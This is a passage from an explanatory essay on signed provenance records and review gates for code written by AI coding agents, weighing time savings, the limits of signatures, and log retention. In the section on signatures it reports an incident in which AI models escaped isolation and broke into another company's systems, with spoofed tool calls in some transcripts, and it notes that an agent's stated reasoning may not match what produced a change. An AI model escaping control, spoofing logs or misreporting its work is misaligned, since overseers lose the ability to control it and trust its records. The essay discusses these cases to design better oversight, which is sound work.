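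The owner field also doesn't guarantee that a particular person will be able to answer questions. When an agent works alone in the paper's second example, the owner is whichever identity the agent runs as. When an agent reviews the change, the owner is an operations team's shared address.

Kainan and Hershman don't report using the system, and all the values in their example are invented. Their employer, JFrog, sells release tools that could store these records and run the gate. Their statement links whole sessions to a whole commit, and they leave line-by-line records like Git AI's to future work. According to Farrag and Saber, a related paper by Velasco and colleagues, *On automated and explainable provenance of AI-generated code*, treats the origin of generated code as a traceability problem. Kainan and Hershman want traceability too, but also want a company to be able to block a change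 because of how an agent made it.

### Whether records save time

Audit trails could speed up delivery if people had to look only at the exceptions. The shop might let a change through when the record shows a permitted model, no protected files and a passing test after the last edit, and send the rest to a reviewer. If its 120 changes a day resembled the work that Khan and Kumar K S studied, the test rule alone would stop about 28 of them, more than the 20 a day that the shop's reviewers can understand. But most of the 28 wouldn't need a reviewer, since the shop could automatically send them back to the agent to run the tests and try again.

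Such a gate checks how the agent worked, so it can miss a fault in the result. Ada's agent followed the ticket and opened the guidelines, but the record would not show whether its limit counted everyone in an office as one customer.

The case for tracing faults faster is stronger. Suppose the shop has merged 2,400 changes in the past month and learns that an attacker has compromised a tool its agents use. If engineers couldn't tell which changes involved the tool, checking all of them at half an hour each would take 1,200 hours. If they searched the session logs and found that 24 changes involved it, checking those would take 12 hours. Kainan and Hershman designed their record for this kind of search, from a tool to the sessions that used it and then to the commits.

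Audits could also go faster, because nobody would have to piece together the history of a change from old tickets and chat messages. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on a reviewer when a change arrives without its reasons, tests or owner. A good record would remove some of that work before the reviewer starts.

These savings are plausible, but Kainan and Hershman don't measure any of them. The closest evidence is more about how carefully developers work than how fast. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 2024 laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 developers worked on short pieces of code. Those who knew that an AI had generated the code searched and checked more, and they repaired it better. The benefit may fade once AI writes most of a company's code, because reviewers can't use a label that appears on nearly every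 change to decide where to look.

The shop has to weigh any savings against the cost of running the collector and the gate. A gate that blocks every change with a missing record will also block good changes whenever the collector breaks.

### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows which signer produced a record and that nobody has altered it since. Kainan and Hershman state that it doesn't show that the record is complete or true. For example, a developer could paste code from a chatbot on her phone, and the collector would not record that conversation.

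Their own example shows how a record can be authentic and wrong. The printed log lists a digest for the finished rate-limiter file, but the value is the digest of an empty file. It is only a placeholder, but a signature would have protected it just as well as the correct digest.

Agents can also make a log misleading. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a good reason to keep the log store and the signing key where the agent can't reach them, and to record what a tool returned as well as what the agent requested. Khan and Kumar K S found that 40 of 3,548 requested file changes never succeeded, so a log of requests alone would have shown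 edits that didn't happen.

Someone can still delete a signed record. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026) describes a system that registers records on a blockchain, so that outsiders can detect later deletion, rewriting or back-dating. The system has run only on a test network with synthetic data, and registering a record doesn't show that it is accurate.

Farrag and Saber looked for a record of the user's check and couldn't find one. Adding a reviewer's name to a signed statement doesn't supply that record, because the reviewer may have reviewed only as a formality. The shop would learn more by asking reviewers to record what they tested, such as orders from several customers in one office.

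The agent's written reasoning needs the most caution. GitHub tells customers that session logs help them understand why its agent made a change. But the model generates that reasoning too, and it may not match what actually produced the change. *AI Identity* (2026) similarly notes that records of an agent's origin can show where it came from but not why it acts as it does. The nuclear software project also found that AI-written summaries of its logs "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making".

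Recorded events are stronger evidence than an agent's explanations. *TraceCoder* (2026) stores each change an agent makes with the test failure that prompted it, so an investigator can rerun the test without having to trust the agent's explanation of the change.

### How much to keep

The most complete logs are the riskiest to store. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of their 45 sessions. Logs can also contain customer data that an agent read while debugging, and everything a developer typed while she was confused or annoyed. If her manager reads the logs before deciding on promotions, she may start asking awkward questions in places that aren't logged.

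Khan and Kumar K S propose a compact record that leaves out prompts, code, reasoning and tool output. In their tests, it took up 20% as much space as the raw logs and contained none of the suspicious strings. It can show that a test ran after the last edit, but not what the developer asked for, which is often the first thing incident reviewers want to know.

Short retention limits privacy risks but can defeat the purpose of the record. GitHub keeps its audit log of Git events for only seven days. The shop could keep full logs for a few months, with tight limits on who may read them, and keep the signed statements for as long as a customer might sue. Kainan and Hershman say an advantage of their format is that the statement survives if the company has to delete a log. Once the log is gone, though, nobody can check the statement against what the agent did.
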